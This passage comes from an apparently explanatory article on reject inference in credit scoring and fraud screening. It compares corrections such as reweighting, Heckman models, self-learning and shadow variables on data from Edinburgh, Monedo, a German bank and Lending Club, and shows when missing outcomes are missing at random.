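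In the earlier paper on reweighting, Crook and Banasik also tested labelling with a cut-off, which they call extrapolation. It raised or lowered the share of applicants the model classified correctly by less than half a percentage point, and they call it "both useless and harmless".

### The default rate mattered more than the ranking

The AUC measures only how well a model orders applicants, but a lender also has to decide where in that order to stop lending. In the Edinburgh studies, the analysts set the cut-off so that the predicted number of good customers equalled the actual number in the training data. With a 20% acceptance rate, 89% of the training cases were good, compared with 67% of all applicants, so too many applicants passed the cut-off.

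| Method, with 20% of applicants accepted | Applicants classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Accepting everyone | 66.6% |
| Accepted-only model with its own cut-off | 70.2% |
| Accepted-only model with a cut-off based on the true default rate of all applicants | 72.6% |
| Model trained on everyone | 73.7% |

Knowing the outcomes of all the rejected applicants would have raised the share classified correctly by 3.5 percentage points, and the default rate of the whole population accounted for 2.4 of these. None of the corrections supplied that rate. The probit with selection classified 69.8% correctly, slightly fewer than the ordinary probit's 70.1%. Its reweighted version classified 56.8% correctly, worse than accepting everyone, and estimated ρ at −0.99.

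In these data, testing a model only on accepted applicants also overstated its performance. At a 20% acceptance rate, the logistic regression trained only on accepted applicants classified 89.3% of held-out accepted applicants correctly, with an AUC of 0.865, but only 70.2% of all applicants, with an AUC of 0.782. Crook and Banasik call this difference "accept analysis delusion". It shrank steadily as the acceptance rate rose, and at 80% the difference in correct classifications was 2.9 percentage points.

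Testing only on accepted applicants can also lead a lender to choose the wrong method. When Crook and Banasik coded the variables as yes-or-no indicators, reweighting at a 20% acceptance rate appeared to raise the AUC from 0.848 to 0.864 among accepted applicants, but lowered it from 0.737 to 0.709 among all applicants. The apparent gain may have been due to chance, since the accepted test sample contained only 70 defaulters, but a lender that didn't know the rejected applicants' outcomes would have had no other evidence.

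### Small firms with invented rejections

A method that uses the old scorecard's risk estimates for rejected applicants can do better if those estimates are good. In *A Maximum Likelihood Approach for Reject Inference*, Chen and Åstebro (2005) used two US government surveys of small firms that record whether a firm had recently fallen at least 60 days behind on a business debt. They built a scorecard from the 1993 survey and used it to "reject" some of the 4,589 firms in that survey and the 2,805 firms in the 1998 survey. The stricter version rejected 38.5% of the 1993 firms and 33.3% of the 1998 firms.

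Chen and Åstebro's method resembles fuzzy augmentation in that each rejected firm enters the logistic regression partly as a defaulter and partly as a repayer, but the proportions come from the old score. They drew a straight line through the default rates of the accepted firms at each score, extended it into the rejected region, and for 1998 averaged the result with the default rates recorded at those scores in 1993. They then measured the default rate among the firms each new model would accept at an approval rate of 80% in 1993 and 82% in 1998.

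| Model, with stricter rejection | 1993 firms | 1998 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all firms | 14.2% | 12.5% |
| Chen and Åstebro's method | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Bound and collapse | 14.6% | 13.0% |
| Accepted-only logistic regression | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| Reweighting | 15.7% | 12.9% |
| Probit with selection | 16.3% | 13.0% |

In 1993 the new method recovered most of the loss, and the probit with selection did worst. But the score used to reject firms came from a model fitted to the outcomes of all 1993 firms, including the rejected ones, so a method that assigns default rates according to this score indirectly uses some of the hidden outcomes. In 1998, when the score was five years old and predicted less well, every correction did worse than leaving the rejected firms out.

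Chen and Åstebro attribute the difference to the type of missing data, regarding the 1993 outcomes as MNAR and the 1998 ones as partly MAR. By the definition in the first section, both sets are MAR without overlap, because the scorecard used only recorded characteristics. The quality of the old score explains the results at least as well. The firms were also survey respondents rather than loan applicants, so the test provides little evidence about how a lender's real applicants differ from one another.

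### Random approvals at an online lender

Data from Monedo, the company in the first section that made small loans in Spain, allow a test with real rejections. They cover applications from 2013 to 2019, with 2,409 characteristics for each, including bank transactions and the time the applicant took to fill in the form. The data include accepted applicants, 18,047 whom Monedo's scorecard rejected, and 1,967 whom the company approved at random. Kozodoi and colleagues, several of whom had worked at Monedo, trained models on the accepted and rejected applicants and tested them on the randomly approved ones.

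They designed a method called bias-aware self-learning, which extends their earlier self-learning procedure. It labels only a few rejected applicants, as follows:

1. Train an isolation forest, an algorithm that detects unusual cases, on the accepted applicants, and use it to discard the rejected applicants least like them. Discarding those most like them is optional, and the version tuned for Monedo dropped only the least similar 1%.
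2. Draw a random sample of the remaining rejected applicants, 30% in Monedo's case.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the accepted loans and score the sample. Label the 1% with the lowest predicted risk as repayers and the 2% with the highest as defaulters, and add them to the training data. Later rounds keep the score thresholds of the first.
4. Train the actual scorecard, a more powerful model that combines many decision trees, on the enlarged data.
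5. Evaluate this scorecard on accepted and rejected applicants together, using the method described below. Repeat from step 2 until the result stops improving, the thresholds select nobody, or five rounds have passed.

With these settings, the first round labels about 160 of the 18,047 rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues found in simulations that labelling more of them made the training data more like the whole population but the scorecard worse, because many of the labels were wrong. The best scorecards used labels for 3% to 9% of rejected applicants.

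The table compares the methods on the randomly approved loans. The last column is the average default rate among the 20% to 40% of applicants whom each model rated safest.

| Training method | AUC | Default rate among the safest-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling every rejected applicant a defaulter | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Probit with selection | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Labels from credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
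| Labelling with a cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Ignoring rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Two-step Heckman correction | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Ignoring the rejected applicants gave a default rate of 23.9%. Four of the eight methods came within a percentage point of that, and three others were more than a point worse. Bias-aware self-learning lowered the rate by 1.8 points, or 18 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans. Ordinary self-learning, without the added steps, did not lower the rate, and the filter in step 1 gave the largest single improvement.

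Kozodoi and colleagues report very small standard errors, but these come from resampling the same 1,967 loans. The safest-rated 30% are about 590 loans, and a default rate measured on that many loans has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same borrowers is more precise than that, but a difference of half a percentage point between parcelling and reweighting still means little.

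The poor result for the probit with selection may be due to Heckman's correction or to the weaker model it was used with. The probit used 65 characteristics and a linear formula, while the model that ignored rejected applicants used all 2,409 and decision trees, and the table has no accepted-only probit for comparison. The two-step version, which used decision trees for the outcome, performed about as well as no correction. It had no instrument, because all 30 characteristics in its selection equation were also in the outcome equation. Kozodoi and colleagues choose variables for each equation by their predictive importance and do not argue for excluding any from the outcome equation. They suspect that Monedo's outcomes were close to MAR because the company had automated its decisions, in which case a selection correction would have had little to correct.

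### Evaluating a model on accepted and rejected applicants

The same researchers found a larger benefit in testing models better. Their "Bayesian evaluation" includes the rejected applicants in the test even though their outcomes are missing:

1. Assemble a test set of accepted and rejected applicants from the same period, in the proportions in which they applied.
2. Give each rejected applicant a probability of default, taken from the scorecard in use or one like it.
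3. Draw an outcome at random for each rejected applicant according to that probability, and compute the performance measure on the whole set.
4. Repeat the draw at least 100 times, until the average settles, and report the average.

In the version of the first example where the lender accepts half of the low-income band by lottery, the 800 accepted borrowers default at 10%. Adding the 200 rejected applicants at their predicted risk of 25% gives 130 expected defaults among 1,000 applicants, which is the correct rate of 13%. In the version with the interviewing officer, the accepted-only model assigns the rejected applicants a 13% risk when the truth is 37%, so the evaluation counts 26 expected defaults among them instead of 74. The method corrects for the mix of people in the test set, but it keeps any error the scorecard makes about people with the same file.

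Bayesian evaluation worked well on Monedo's data. Kozodoi and colleagues compared each method's estimate of a scorecard's performance with the scorecard's actual performance on the randomly approved loans. Estimates of AUC from accepted loans alone had a root mean squared error of 0.123, compared with 0.011 for Bayesian evaluation. For the default rate among the safest-rated applicants, the error was 3.6 percentage points using accepted loans alone, 3.2 after reweighting them, and 1.3 with Bayesian evaluation. A "doubly robust" estimator, which combines reweighting with predictions for the missing outcomes, was off by 11.7 points.

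The improvement was smaller in their simulation, where the error fell from 20 points to 9, so the evaluation remained far from accurate. The evaluation still beat testing on accepted cases when the researchers corrupted the default probabilities, and when overrides made the outcomes missing not at random (MNAR).

A lender can use a better estimate of the default rate to choose how many people to accept. To value this, Kozodoi and colleagues assumed an average loan A of $375 and an interest rate i of 17.33%, from US statistics on small loans. If a share L of the amount due is lost on each default, and a share p of borrowers default, the average profit per loan is

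A(1 + i)(1 − pL) − A.

With L at 50%, lending is profitable only if p is below about 29.5%, so a lender that underestimates p will accept too many people. The researchers let each evaluation method choose the most profitable acceptance rate between 10% and 50%, and compared actual profits. At that loss rate, they report that Bayesian evaluation gained $29.27 per loan. Bias-aware self-learning gained $2.97 over reweighting, the method closest to it on default rates.

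Kozodoi and colleagues describe the $29.27 as a profit improvement of about 8%, but it is 8% of the amount lent, not of the profit. It is also hard to reconcile with another figure in the same analysis, where the largest gain at any loss rate is 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or $21.26 on a $375 loan. Both figures are per loan or per dollar lent, so they leave out any change in the number of loans. The gain disappears when the lender loses very little or almost everything on a default, because every method then recommends the same acceptance rate.

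Better training achieved at most 2.07 cents per dollar, well below even the lower figure. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has modest potential and that lenders should first improve how they evaluate their scorecards. The Edinburgh data, from a different country, product and decade, support this conclusion, since most of the avoidable error there came from not knowing the population's default rate.

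### Rejections that depend on unrecorded information

Neither lender was typical of consumer credit. About a third of the Edinburgh applicants defaulted, as did two-thirds of the applicants Monedo approved at random. In the French portfolios mentioned earlier, 2% to 6% of borrowers defaulted. The Edinburgh product dates from 1997, and its models used 30 variables. Monedo's loans were small and its data unusually rich. When Kozodoi and colleagues removed groups of characteristics to imitate a traditional bank, the gains from both of their methods shrank. In their simulations, self-learning helped only when the lender accepted fewer than about 20% of applicants, in a population where 70% would default.

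A more serious gap is that none of these studies included decisions like the loan officer's in the first example, which relied on an interview that left no record. Heckman designed the correction for such cases. In the Edinburgh and small-firm studies, a formula using recorded variables rejected people after the fact, and at Monedo an automated scorecard rejected them. The near-zero estimates of ρ in the Edinburgh data therefore do not show that ρ would be near zero at a lender whose staff use their own judgement.

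The only evidence here on lending decisions that use information missing from the scorecard comes from a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues. They gave each applicant three characteristics, hid one from the scorecard, and let the simulated lender use it to override a growing share of the scorecard's decisions. Heckman's model performed badly without overrides but outperformed bias-aware self-learning once overrides affected more than about 20% of applications. The researchers think this many overrides would be implausible at lenders that automate their decisions but realistic at some banks, which they say would be better served by a Heckman-type model.

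## What changes when a learned model decides who is accepted

Many lenders now make loan decisions with a learned acceptance rule instead of leaving them to an officer. A model trained to predict default scores each applicant, and a cut-off on that score determines who gets a loan. A learned rule differs from Heckman's model in almost every respect.

| Heckman's model assumes | A learned rule that the lender always follows |
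|---|---|
| The analyst must estimate how acceptance depends on recorded characteristics | The lender has the model and the cut-off |
| Unrecorded causes also affect acceptance | The recorded inputs settle every decision |
| These causes may be correlated with unrecorded causes of the outcome | No unrecorded causes affect acceptance, so there is no correlation |
| Every applicant has some chance of acceptance | The chance is either 0 or 1 |
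| Each applicant has one outcome, whether or not anyone sees it | The outcome may depend on the amount and price of the loan, which the score may also set |

### The lender already has the selection equation

Heckman's first step estimates the selection equation from past decisions. A lender with a learned rule can skip this step because it already knows the equation, which is S = 1 if g(x) < c, where g(x) is the model's predicted default risk and c is the cut-off. The lender can also rerun the old model on stored applications and compare the results with the recorded decisions. If they agree every time, acceptance is a function of X alone. P(S = 1 | X, Y) is then 0 or 1 for each X, whatever Y is, so the outcomes are missing at random (MAR).

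A lender can't tell from the loan file alone whether outcomes are MAR, but it can find out by rerunning the rule, which gives evidence about the decisions instead of the outcomes. It can't rerun a loan officer's judgement. To rerun the rule, the lender must have kept the inputs as they were on the day of the decision. If it has since updated an applicant's income, for example, the rerun may give a different decision.

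Outsiders know less about how a lender decides. The British lender that accepted almost everyone told Banasik and Crook what it would normally have decided for each applicant but little about how, so they had to invent an acceptance rule for their tests.

### Why the inverse Mills ratio corrects nothing

The selection equation can be written as S = 1 if w′γ + τu > 0, where u represents unrecorded causes and τ measures their influence on the decision. Dividing by τ restores Heckman's form with a selection index of w′γ/τ. For an accepted applicant with w′γ = 1, reducing τ from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 raises the index from 1 to 2 to 4 and lowers the inverse Mills ratio λ from 0.29 to 0.055 to 0.0001. When τ reaches zero, λ is zero for every accepted applicant, so the correction term ρσλ vanishes whatever the value of ρσ. The corresponding term for rejected applicants vanishes too, and Heckman's method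 becomes an ordinary regression on the accepted loans.

The first step may not produce an estimate. If the characteristics separate accepted from rejected applicants perfectly, the probit's fit keeps improving as its coefficients grow, so no finite values are best. Reweighting then has no effect, because every accepted loan has an acceptance probability of 1 and so keeps a weight of 1. Banasik and Crook find it paradoxical that perfect knowledge of the acceptance process stops both methods from working.

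An analyst who doesn't have the model's acceptance rule and approximates it with a probit will get values of λ above zero for applicants near the cut-off. These values can then pick up errors in the functional form of the outcome equation, as they can when a variable is wrongly excluded from it, and the analyst may mistake this for evidence of unrecorded information.

### Extrapolating across the cut-off

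In Heckman's model, unrecorded factors that affect acceptance bias the outcomes of accepted applicants. They also create overlap, meaning that every applicant has some chance of a loan, because the normal distribution of these factors is never zero. A rule that determines acceptance entirely from recorded data removes both the bias and the overlap.

Suppose a lender rejects only applicants who have both a low income and a short time in their job. Among accepted applicants, the default rate is 3% for those with a high income and a long time in their job, 8% for those with a high income and a short time, and 10% for those with a low income and a long time. The table gives four models' predictions for the rejected group.

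| Model trained on the accepted loans | Predicted default rate for low income and a short time in the job |
|---|---|
| Decision tree that splits on time in the job first | 8% |
| Decision tree that splits on income first | 10% |
| Linear model, which adds the effects on the default rate | 15% |
| Logistic regression, which multiplies the effects on the odds | 24% |

All four models reproduce the three known rates exactly, so no test on accepted loans can rank them. More loans of the same kind would make the three known rates more precise but leave the fourth as uncertain as before. Heckman's correction would not change any of the predictions.

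The loss of overlap can be hard to notice. The lender in this example has made loans to people with low incomes and to people with a short time in their job, but none to people with both. Checking one characteristic at a time would therefore reveal no gap. A file like Monedo's, with 2,409 characteristics, has far too many combinations to check each one.

Decision trees treat rejected applicants like some group of accepted ones, which is usually too optimistic. Kozodoi and colleagues give this as one reason for using logistic regression to label rejected applicants. Logistic regression can extend a trend beyond the accepted range, but the trend may not continue. Banasik and Crook illustrate this with a relationship that looks straight among accepted applicants but bends below the cut-off, where the lender has no loan data to show the bend.

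Åstebro (2003) argued that lenders do not need reject inference if outcomes are missing at random (MAR). With a hard cut-off, skipping it is safe only if the model has the right form. In a simulation by Ehrhardt and colleagues, reweighting and parcelling made a model with the wrong form worse.

### How unrecorded information returns

Few lenders apply one rule to one set of inputs for years, so unrecorded information can again influence who is accepted. If applicants without repayment outcomes are riskier than accepted applicants with the same file, a model trained on accepted loans underestimates risk, and if they are safer, it overestimates risk.

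Suppose that 1,000 applicants pass the cut-off, but staff override the scorecard and reject 100 of them because of court judgments that it ignores. Of these 100, 50 would default. The other 900 get loans and default at 15%. The default rate for all 1,000 would be 18.5%, as the lender will discover if it drops the manual check. If staff keep rejecting such applicants, 15% remains the right forecast for the people who get loans.

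Staff also override the scorecard in the other direction. Ehrhardt and colleagues mention applicants whom the scorecard rejects but an employee finances by hand, perhaps after seeing proof that they are reliable. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall just below the cut-off and 30% of them would default. Staff approve 50, of whom 4 default. These are the only loans in this range, so a flexible model will learn a default rate of 8% there. Without them, it would have had to extrapolate from applicants just above the cut-off, who might default at 20%, which is closer to the true rate. A few well-chosen exceptions can therefore make the model less accurate.

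Both kinds of override make the model too optimistic if staff judge well. If staff reject good applicants out of prejudice, the model will be too pessimistic about those applicants. If their exceptions are arbitrary, the outcomes remain MAR and the exceptions provide some useful overlap.

A lender's records may mix automated and human decisions. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* describes a large bank that received 95,041 requests to restructure loans in March 2016. The bank's algorithm processed 64,950 of them (68%), mostly the straightforward ones, and credit officers handled most of the others. In records like these, the argument for MAR covers only the automated decisions, while decisions on the harder cases depend on what the officers knew. A lender that records who made each decision can at least analyse the two groups separately.

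A new model may lack a characteristic that the old one used. In the first example, suppose the old scorecard accepted only the low-income applicants with a steady employer, who default at 10%. If the new model does not include the employer, it will predict a 10% default rate for all low-income applicants, when the true rate is 25%.

Losing the employer column also changes which assumption fails. When the column is in the data, the outcomes are MAR, but there is no overlap because nobody without a steady employer got a loan. Without it, the lender appears to have accepted half of a band of similar applicants, so there is overlap but the outcomes are MNAR. Neither version of the data contains the default rate of people without a steady employer, but only the version with the column shows that these people are missing from the accepted loans.

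Lenders can guard against this by storing each applicant's old score. The rule used its inputs only to compute the score, so applicants with the same score and cut-off got the same decision. Recording the score with the other characteristics makes the outcomes missing at random (MAR) again even if the inputs are gone, but the outcomes below the cut-off are still missing.

**Changes between model versions.** Kozodoi and colleagues say that data from several scorecards are still MAR if the lender has documented every change and knows the whole acceptance policy. Suppose one version accepts all 500 low-income applicants in a good year, when 8% default, and the next version rejects another 500 in a recession, when 25% would have defaulted. If the lender pools the two years and loses track of which version made each decision, its file will show a default rate of 8% for a group whose true rate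 is 16.5%. The bias is optimistic because the lender tightened its rule as risk rose. If it had accepted the group in the recession and rejected it in the good year, the file would show 25% and the model would be too pessimistic.

Accepted applicants who borrow elsewhere leave no repayment outcome either. Suppose 1,000 applicants with identical application data receive offers. The 300 who go elsewhere would default at 5%, and the 700 who take the loan default at 10%. The lender observes a 10% default rate, but the rate for everyone who received an offer would be 8.5%. A model trained on these loans therefore overestimates risk for applicants in general, although 10% is the right forecast for customers who take the loan on the current terms. Early repayment can have a similar effect. Kozodoi and colleagues class it as a cause of outcomes that are missing not at random (MNAR), and a lender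 that drops these loans from its data because they ended early removes mostly good customers.

These biases can partly cancel out. A lender whose staff reject risky applicants and whose safest customers go elsewhere can't tell from its own loans which effect is larger.

### A dispute over the label

Researchers disagree about how to classify the missing outcomes when a scorecard decides who is accepted. Kozodoi and colleagues say that outcomes are MAR if the lender uses only the recorded characteristics. Bücker reports that the German bank from the first section based its decisions on a scorecard with 13 characteristics. Bücker calls the missing outcomes "nonignorable by construction" (here, MNAR) because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default.

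That reason isn't sufficient, because the bank's judgement came from the 13 characteristics. Two applicants with the same 13 values got the same score, even if one would have repaid and the other would not. Rejected applicants as a whole may well be much riskier than accepted ones, but MAR allows this. A theoretical model later in Bücker's paper assumes MAR, because acceptance in it depends only on the score and on random noise unrelated to the applicant's characteristics or outcome.

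Kozodoi and colleagues' label is therefore right if the analyst has all 13 characteristics the scorecard used and the bank always followed the scorecard. Bücker's label is right if the analyst lacks some of those characteristics, or if the bank also based its decisions on something else that affects repayment.

There are signs that the bank acted on something besides the 13 characteristics. The borrower who would count for 307 applicants after reweighting got a loan, although Bücker's fitted model put the chance of acceptance at only about 1 in 300. If the bank's rule used only those characteristics and the fitted model has the right form, this should not happen. Staff may have made exceptions, or the fitted model may be wrong.

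Bücker's reanalysis also tried to estimate the direct effect of creditworthiness on acceptance, using months at the current address as the shadow variable. Among applicants with the same characteristics, the odds of acceptance were between 1.6 and about 630,000 times as high for those who would repay. That range excludes 1, the value under MAR, but Bücker does not claim that the result is statistically reliable. Months at the current address hardly predicts default (its chi-squared statistic is 0.33, and Bücker's standard is 10), so the data do not settle whether creditworthiness affects acceptance directly.

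### Fraud screening at eBay and Coinbase

Online marketplaces use models to block payments that look fraudulent, and they learn which approved payments were fraudulent when cardholders dispute the charges. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how eBay tried to learn from blocked payments too, by training a new blocking policy on about 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million payments that older models and rules had blocked.

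Reinforcement learning trains the policy by rewarding good decisions, so it needs a way to score decisions on blocked payments. A language model wrote the reward formula. It had access to the scores that two older generations of models had given each blocked payment, but the formula that performed best did not use them. That formula rewards blocking when the newest model's fraud score exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 0.45 to 0.80 depending on the type of buyer.

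This is a form of labelling with a cut-off, and it assumes that the new scores are accurate for blocked payments. Qu and colleagues warn that the assumption fails where the older system blocked a payment because of features that are not available to the newest models. If those features were real signs of fraud, the new policy will let too many such payments through. The stored scores could have helped, because they summarise the inputs of the older models, though eBay's separate blocking rules may have used other information.

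On payments from April to July 2026, with both policies set to catch 80% of fraud by value, 55.2% of the money that the new policy blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50.4% for a policy trained only on approved payments. But these measures need fraud labels, which blocked payments never get, so the test does not show how the new policy would treat payments like those that the older system blocked. In the training data, those blocked payments outnumbered the approved ones by almost two to one.

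The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has the same gap, and Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, fill it by extrapolating from payments just below the blocking threshold. Their system gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5 and blocks levels 4 and 5. To find level-4 payments that it could safely release, it looks at similar level-3 payments that went through. It releases a group only if the fraud rate among those level-3 payments, plus a margin for chance, is below the fraud rate among the payments it normally blocks. Level-3 payments should be safer than level-4 ones, so their fraud rate will tend to understate the fraud that a release would let in. The system limits the damage by never releasing level-5 payments.

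### One applicant, several possible outcomes

*Credit Risk Modeling Using Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation* notes that lenders may use the predicted default risk to set a loan's amount, interest rate and term as well as to accept or decline the applicant. The outcome Y then depends on what the lender offers. An applicant might repay $500 but default on $5,000, or repay at 10% interest but fall behind at 40%. The default rate of the rejected applicants is therefore undefined until someone specifies which loans they would have received.

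The credit-scoring studies covered so far mostly treat the outcome as a single fact about the applicant. Kozodoi and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on self-learning, assume that all good loans are worth the same to the lender and all bad loans cost it the same. They justify this by pointing to stable interest rates at fixed terms and the uncertain link between loan amount and default. The assumption is reasonable for a lender that sells one small standard loan, but less reasonable for one that sets prices by score.

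Suppose a lender sorts applicants into four bands by score, charges higher interest rates in riskier bands, and rejects band D. The table compares two explanations of its loan records. In one, the interest rate has no effect on default, and each step down in band adds 5 percentage points of default risk. In the other, each step down adds 3 points, and each extra 10 percentage points of interest adds another 2.

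| Band | Interest rate | Default rate if price has no effect | Default rate if price matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| B | 20% | 9% | 9% |
| C | 30% | 14% | 14% |
| D (rejected) | 40% | 19% | 19% |
| D (rejected) | 10% | 19% | 13% |

Both explanations fit the lender's loans exactly. They also predict the same repayment for band D if the lender continues its pricing pattern and charges 40%, but different repayment if it offers band D a cheap loan, which might be the only kind worth making. The score determines the price, so the lender has never seen similar applicants pay different rates. This is another failure of overlap, and it affects accepted applicants too, since the lender does not know how band C would repay at 10%.

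Price also affects who takes the loan. If the lender raises the rate for band C, safer applicants are the most likely to find a better offer elsewhere, so the default rate among those who stay can rise even if the higher payments cause no one to default. To separate these effects, the lender would have to offer different prices to similar applicants and record who declined as well as who defaulted.

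## Why an accurate learned rule leaves no variable to correct with

When staff override a scorecard, or a lender has lost some of an old scorecard's inputs, unrecorded information affects who gets a loan. To correct for it, the lender needs an instrument, which affects acceptance but not repayment, or a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but does not affect acceptance. Either is hard to find on the application form, because a score trained to predict default gives weight to the characteristics that predict default and ignores the others. Bücker proves that, under certain conditions, this rules out a shadow variable among the score's inputs. A similar argument applies to instruments.

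### Why a useful predictor cannot be a shadow variable

In the earlier phone-bill example, the loan officer never saw the bills. Suppose now that the lender's score does use late phone bills, and that 1,000 applicants differ only in whether they have any. The lender accepts 60% of those with late bills and 80% of the others, choosing at random within each group.

| | Late phone bills | No late phone bills |
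|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Default rate | 50% | 12.5% |
| Accepted | 120 | 640 |
| Defaults among accepted | 60 | 80 |
| Rejected | 80 | 160 |
| Defaults there would have been among rejected | 40 | 20 |

Among accepted applicants, 60 of the 140 defaulters (43%) and 60 of the 620 repayers (10%) have late bills. If the same proportions held among the 240 rejected applicants, 80 of whom have late bills, then 171 of the 240 (71%) would have defaulted. The true number is 60 (25%). The estimate is too high because late bills are more common among rejected applicants partly as a result of the score counting against people who have them.

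Bücker's first proposition generalises the example. Z is the candidate shadow variable, X is the other characteristics, and g(X, Z) is the score, or predicted risk of default. The proof has four steps.

1. Acceptance depends on the score and on chance, and the chance element is unrelated to the outcome and the characteristics. So P(S = 1 | Y, X, Z) = a(g(X, Z)), where the acceptance probability a falls with every increase in predicted risk.
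2. If Z is a valid shadow variable, this probability must not change with Z once Y and X are given.
3. Because a falls with every increase in risk, equal probabilities mean equal scores. Among applicants with the same X, the score therefore cannot vary with Z.
4. The score is the best predictor of default that its type of model can produce. Since it ignores Z, the best predictor without Z is just as accurate.

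So if a characteristic makes the score more accurate, it can't be a valid shadow variable. A second proposition is that Z satisfies the exclusion restriction exactly when the score doesn't depend on it. The result is informative only if Z varies among applicants with the same X. For example, if Z records whether the applicant is over 60 and X already includes age, adding Z can't make any score more accurate.

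In the phone-bill example, the lender didn't need a shadow variable. Applicants with late bills default at 50% and the others at 12.5%, whether accepted or rejected, so estimating defaults separately for each group gives the correct total of 60. The proposition's first step always removes the need for a shadow variable, because it makes outcomes missing at random (MAR).

The proof also extends to cases where a lender does need a correction. Suppose staff act on unrecorded information related to default, as well as on the score. Among applicants with the same X, those who would default and those who would repay then have different acceptance curves, but each curve still falls as the score rises. If this information is unrelated to Z among applicants with the same outcome and the same X, the remaining steps of the proof apply to each curve separately. If it is related to Z, then Z could qualify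 only if that relationship happened to cancel Z's effect on the score exactly.

### What a hard cut-off changes

Bücker's condition that acceptance falls with every increase in risk excludes a rule that accepts everyone with a predicted risk below 20% and nobody above it, because a characteristic can then change the score without changing any decision. Bücker states the condition for the decision itself, which a yes-or-no decision can't literally meet. The proof requires it only for the probability of acceptance, so some randomness around the cut-off is enough.

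Suppose high-income applicants default at 3% without late phone bills and 8% with them, while low-income applicants default at 30% and 45%. With a cut-off at 20%, income alone determines every decision, although the score also uses the phone bills. Late bills predict default and have no effect on acceptance among applicants with the same income, so they are a valid shadow variable.

But the lender has no loans to low-income applicants, so it can't find out how common late bills are among low-income defaulters. It could only assume that the rate is the same as among high-income defaulters. The same problem arises with any hard cut-off. If Z never changes a decision, then X alone determines acceptance, and for each value of X the lender has accepted either everyone or no one. The shadow-variable method requires overlap, but under a hard cut-off, Z can be a valid shadow variable only when overlap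 fails.

### The German bank's excluded variable

*Reject inference in consumer credit scoring with nonignorable missing data* (Bücker, van Kampen and Krämer, 2013) applied a shadow-variable method to the German bank's applications. The researchers found that the scorecard's coefficients differed significantly from those of a model that ignored refused customers, and that default forecasts improved. They concluded that banks should not ignore these customers. But the bank has outcomes only for the people it accepted, so its data can't show whether forecasts improved for refused customers.

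The 2026 paper reanalyses this study, in which the bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants and 169 of those accepted defaulted. It reproduces the published coefficients almost exactly, then examines the variable on which the method depended. That variable was months at the current address, one of 13 characteristics. The 2013 study left it out of the acceptance equation because it was the least significant predictor of acceptance (p = 0.939), but did not check whether it predicted default.

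Bücker uses a chi-squared statistic to measure how much a default model's fit improves when the analyst adds the characteristic. A characteristic unrelated to default would score about 1 on average, and Bücker uses a threshold of 10, which econometricians conventionally apply to instruments. Months at the current address scored 0.33. Formal procedures that search for a shadow variable would probably have picked it too, because they test whether a variable is absent from the acceptance decision but assume it is related to the outcome.

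The weak variable made the results unreliable. The 2013 estimate implies that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for would-be repayers as for would-be defaulters with the same characteristics. Bücker's 95% range, given in the previous section, is extremely wide, and the 99% range has no lower limit. At the published estimate, the 4,000 loans contained about as much information as 154 equally weighted ones.

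None of the other characteristics would have worked better. For four of the 13, tests did not reject the assumption that they played no part in acceptance, but none of these four scored above 3.0 on predicting default, well short of the standard of 10. Only the credit bureau score met that standard, at 16.8, and it had the third-strongest influence on the acceptance decision. With only 169 defaults, a characteristic could be moderately useful for predicting default and still score below 10, so a larger file would be a better test.

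### Lending Club's 1.84 million applications

The US online lender's file for 2014 contains 1,839,397 applications, which led to 223,102 loans and 41,161 defaults. Bücker screened six characteristics. Almost any relationship is statistically significant in a file this large, so the comparison uses the share of a model's initial lack of fit that each characteristic removes. The credit score was the best predictor of default, but it removed only 1.71%. By the same measure, its relationship with acceptance was about five times as strong. None of the six characteristics passed the test for having no part in acceptance.

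The result for the credit score depends on how the analyst codes it. Lending Club had a minimum score, so acceptance jumps at that point, which a straight-line effect can't represent. With a straight-line effect, the score appeared to matter about equally for acceptance and repayment. Bücker therefore divided the score into bands.

The company's files also record accepted and rejected applications differently. Mansouri notes that the credit score of a funded loan is the midpoint of an interval, while a rejected application has the score itself. This is probably why the lowest funded score in 2014 is 662 when the company's minimum was 660. Rejected applications also show the full amount requested, whereas the amount of a funded loan may be lower because the credit department can reduce it. Such differences can make a characteristic appear to affect acceptance when it does not, and with 1.8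 million applications even a small difference would fail the test. But they can't explain the result for the credit score, since about two-thirds of the declined applicants scored lower than anyone who received a loan.

Another limitation of the test for having no part in acceptance is that a valid shadow variable can fail it. A valid shadow variable predicts the outcome. If acceptance is related to the outcome even among applicants with the same characteristics, the variable will also be related to acceptance unless the analyst controls for the outcome, which is unknown for rejected applicants. Bücker simulated a variable that was a valid shadow variable by design, and its chi-squared statistic in the acceptance model still reached 157. The two screens found no characteristic that a lender could defend as a shadow variable, which is consistent with the propositions, but they can't show that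 every characteristic violated the restriction.

### When the score uses a characteristic only partly

Bücker tested whether a characteristic that a score uses only a little is nearly valid, using a simulated scorecard that could use only straight-line effects. Bücker changed one characteristic's effect on default in steps from a straight line, which the scorecard could use, to a square, which it could not. In the table, an alignment of 1 means the scorecard could use the whole effect, and 0 means it could use none. The next two columns give the characteristic's contributions to predicting default and to predicting acceptance, in the measure of fit from the Lending Club screen.

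| Alignment | Form of the characteristic | Predicting default | Predicting acceptance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Plain value | 0.0640 | 0.0477 | 1.34 |
| 0.8 | Plain value | 0.0459 | 0.0338 | 1.36 |
| 0.6 | Plain value | 0.0255 | 0.0193 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | Plain value | 0.0185 | 0.0142 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | Square | 0.0172 | 0.0001 | 285 |
| 0.2 | Square | 0.0358 | 0.0000 | 1,310 |
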